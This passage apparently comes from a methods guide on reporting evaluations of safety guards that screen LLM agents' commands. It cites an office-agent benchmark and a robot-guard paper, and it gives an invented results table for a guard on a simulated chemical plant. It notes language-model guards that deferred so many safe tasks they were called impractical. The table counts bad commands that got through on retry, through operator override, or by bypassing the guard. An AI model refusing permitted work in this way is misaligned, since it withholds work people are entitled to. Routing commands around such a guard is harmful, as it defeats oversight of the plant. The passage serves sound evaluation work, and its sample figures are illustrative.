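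Leaving out unresolved cases can hide the hardest ones. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark for office software agents, has an "inconclusive" verdict and divides the number of unsafe runs by all scheduled runs. Suppose 40 of its 328 cases were unsafe and another 40 inconclusive. A report could give three unsafe rates in one line: 12.2% of all cases, 13.9% of resolved cases, and 24.4% of all cases if every inconclusive one was unsafe.

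The same applies when a guard defers a decision. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) reports deferrals separately from the shares of safe and unsafe tasks that each guard accepts. The language-model guards it compared accepted no unsafe tasks, but they deferred so many safe ones that the paper calls them impractical. Without the deferral rate, these guards would have looked perfectly safe, with no visible drawback.

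### A filled-in report

Misra and colleagues recommend reporting every check a proposal failed, identifying the first, and counting unreadable outputs separately. They also ask for results by case and plant, and for the versions and simulator settings needed to repeat the test. According to Or, a rate based on no cases should be reported as "not applicable", as it would be for the dry-room plant's unused check for recent human changes.

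The invented report below applies these rules to Guard A. It describes a 35-day trial on a simulated reactor and column with operators on shift. Reviewers classified each proposal using a separate simulation.

| Item | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Unit | First attempts; a modified command counts as blocked |
| Classified proposals | 10,000, of which 100 bad |
| Bad proposals | 95 blocked, 5 passed |
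| Sound proposals | 198 blocked, 9,702 passed |
| Block rate | 2.93% (2.6 to 3.3%) |
| Miss rate | 5.0% (2.2 to 11.2%) |
| False-block rate | 2.0% (1.7 to 2.3%) |
| Timing | All blocks came before the write |
| Unclassified | 12 further passes; the miss rate is 15% if all were bad |
| Unreadable outputs | 31, with no command sent |
| Coverage | 9,864 of 9,900 agent commands at the controller went through the guard (99.6%); 1 of the other 36 was bad |
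| Retries, at most one per block | 180, of which 120 passed (2 bad) and 60 did not |
| Operator overrides | 25 blocked commands sent anyway (3 bad) |
| Fallback: hold | 118 cases, 5 plant stops |
| Fallback: operator chose another action | 18 cases, 2 plant stops |
| Fallback: backup controller | 12 cases, no plant stops |
| Versions | Language model build 0914, temperature 0.3; prompt 22; limits file 14; guard 2.3; simulator 5.1 |

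| Main hazard | Bad proposals | Missed | Miss rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column pressure | 40 | 1 | 2.5% (0.4 to 13%) |
| Liquid level | 30 | 1 | 3.3% (0.6 to 17%) |
| Reactor temperature | 20 | 0 | 0% (0 to 16%) |
| Invented or outdated reading | 10 | 3 | 30% (11 to 60%) |

| Check | Bad proposals blocked | By this check alone | Sound proposals blocked | By this check alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
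| Command limits | 40 | 8 | 30 | 14 |
| Grounding | 30 | 13 | 120 | 110 |
| Rollout | 72 | 32 | 70 | 52 |

The intervals are two-sided Wilson intervals. They treat the proposals as independent, so they are too narrow if many proposals came from the same few faults.

Eleven bad commands are known to have reached the simulated plant. The guard missed five on the first attempt and two more on retry, operators sent three by overriding blocks, and one bypassed the guard. Three of the five first-attempt misses involved invented or outdated readings, so grounding is the obvious check to improve. The grounding check was also solely responsible for 110 of the 198 false blocks, but removing it would let through 13 more bad proposals.
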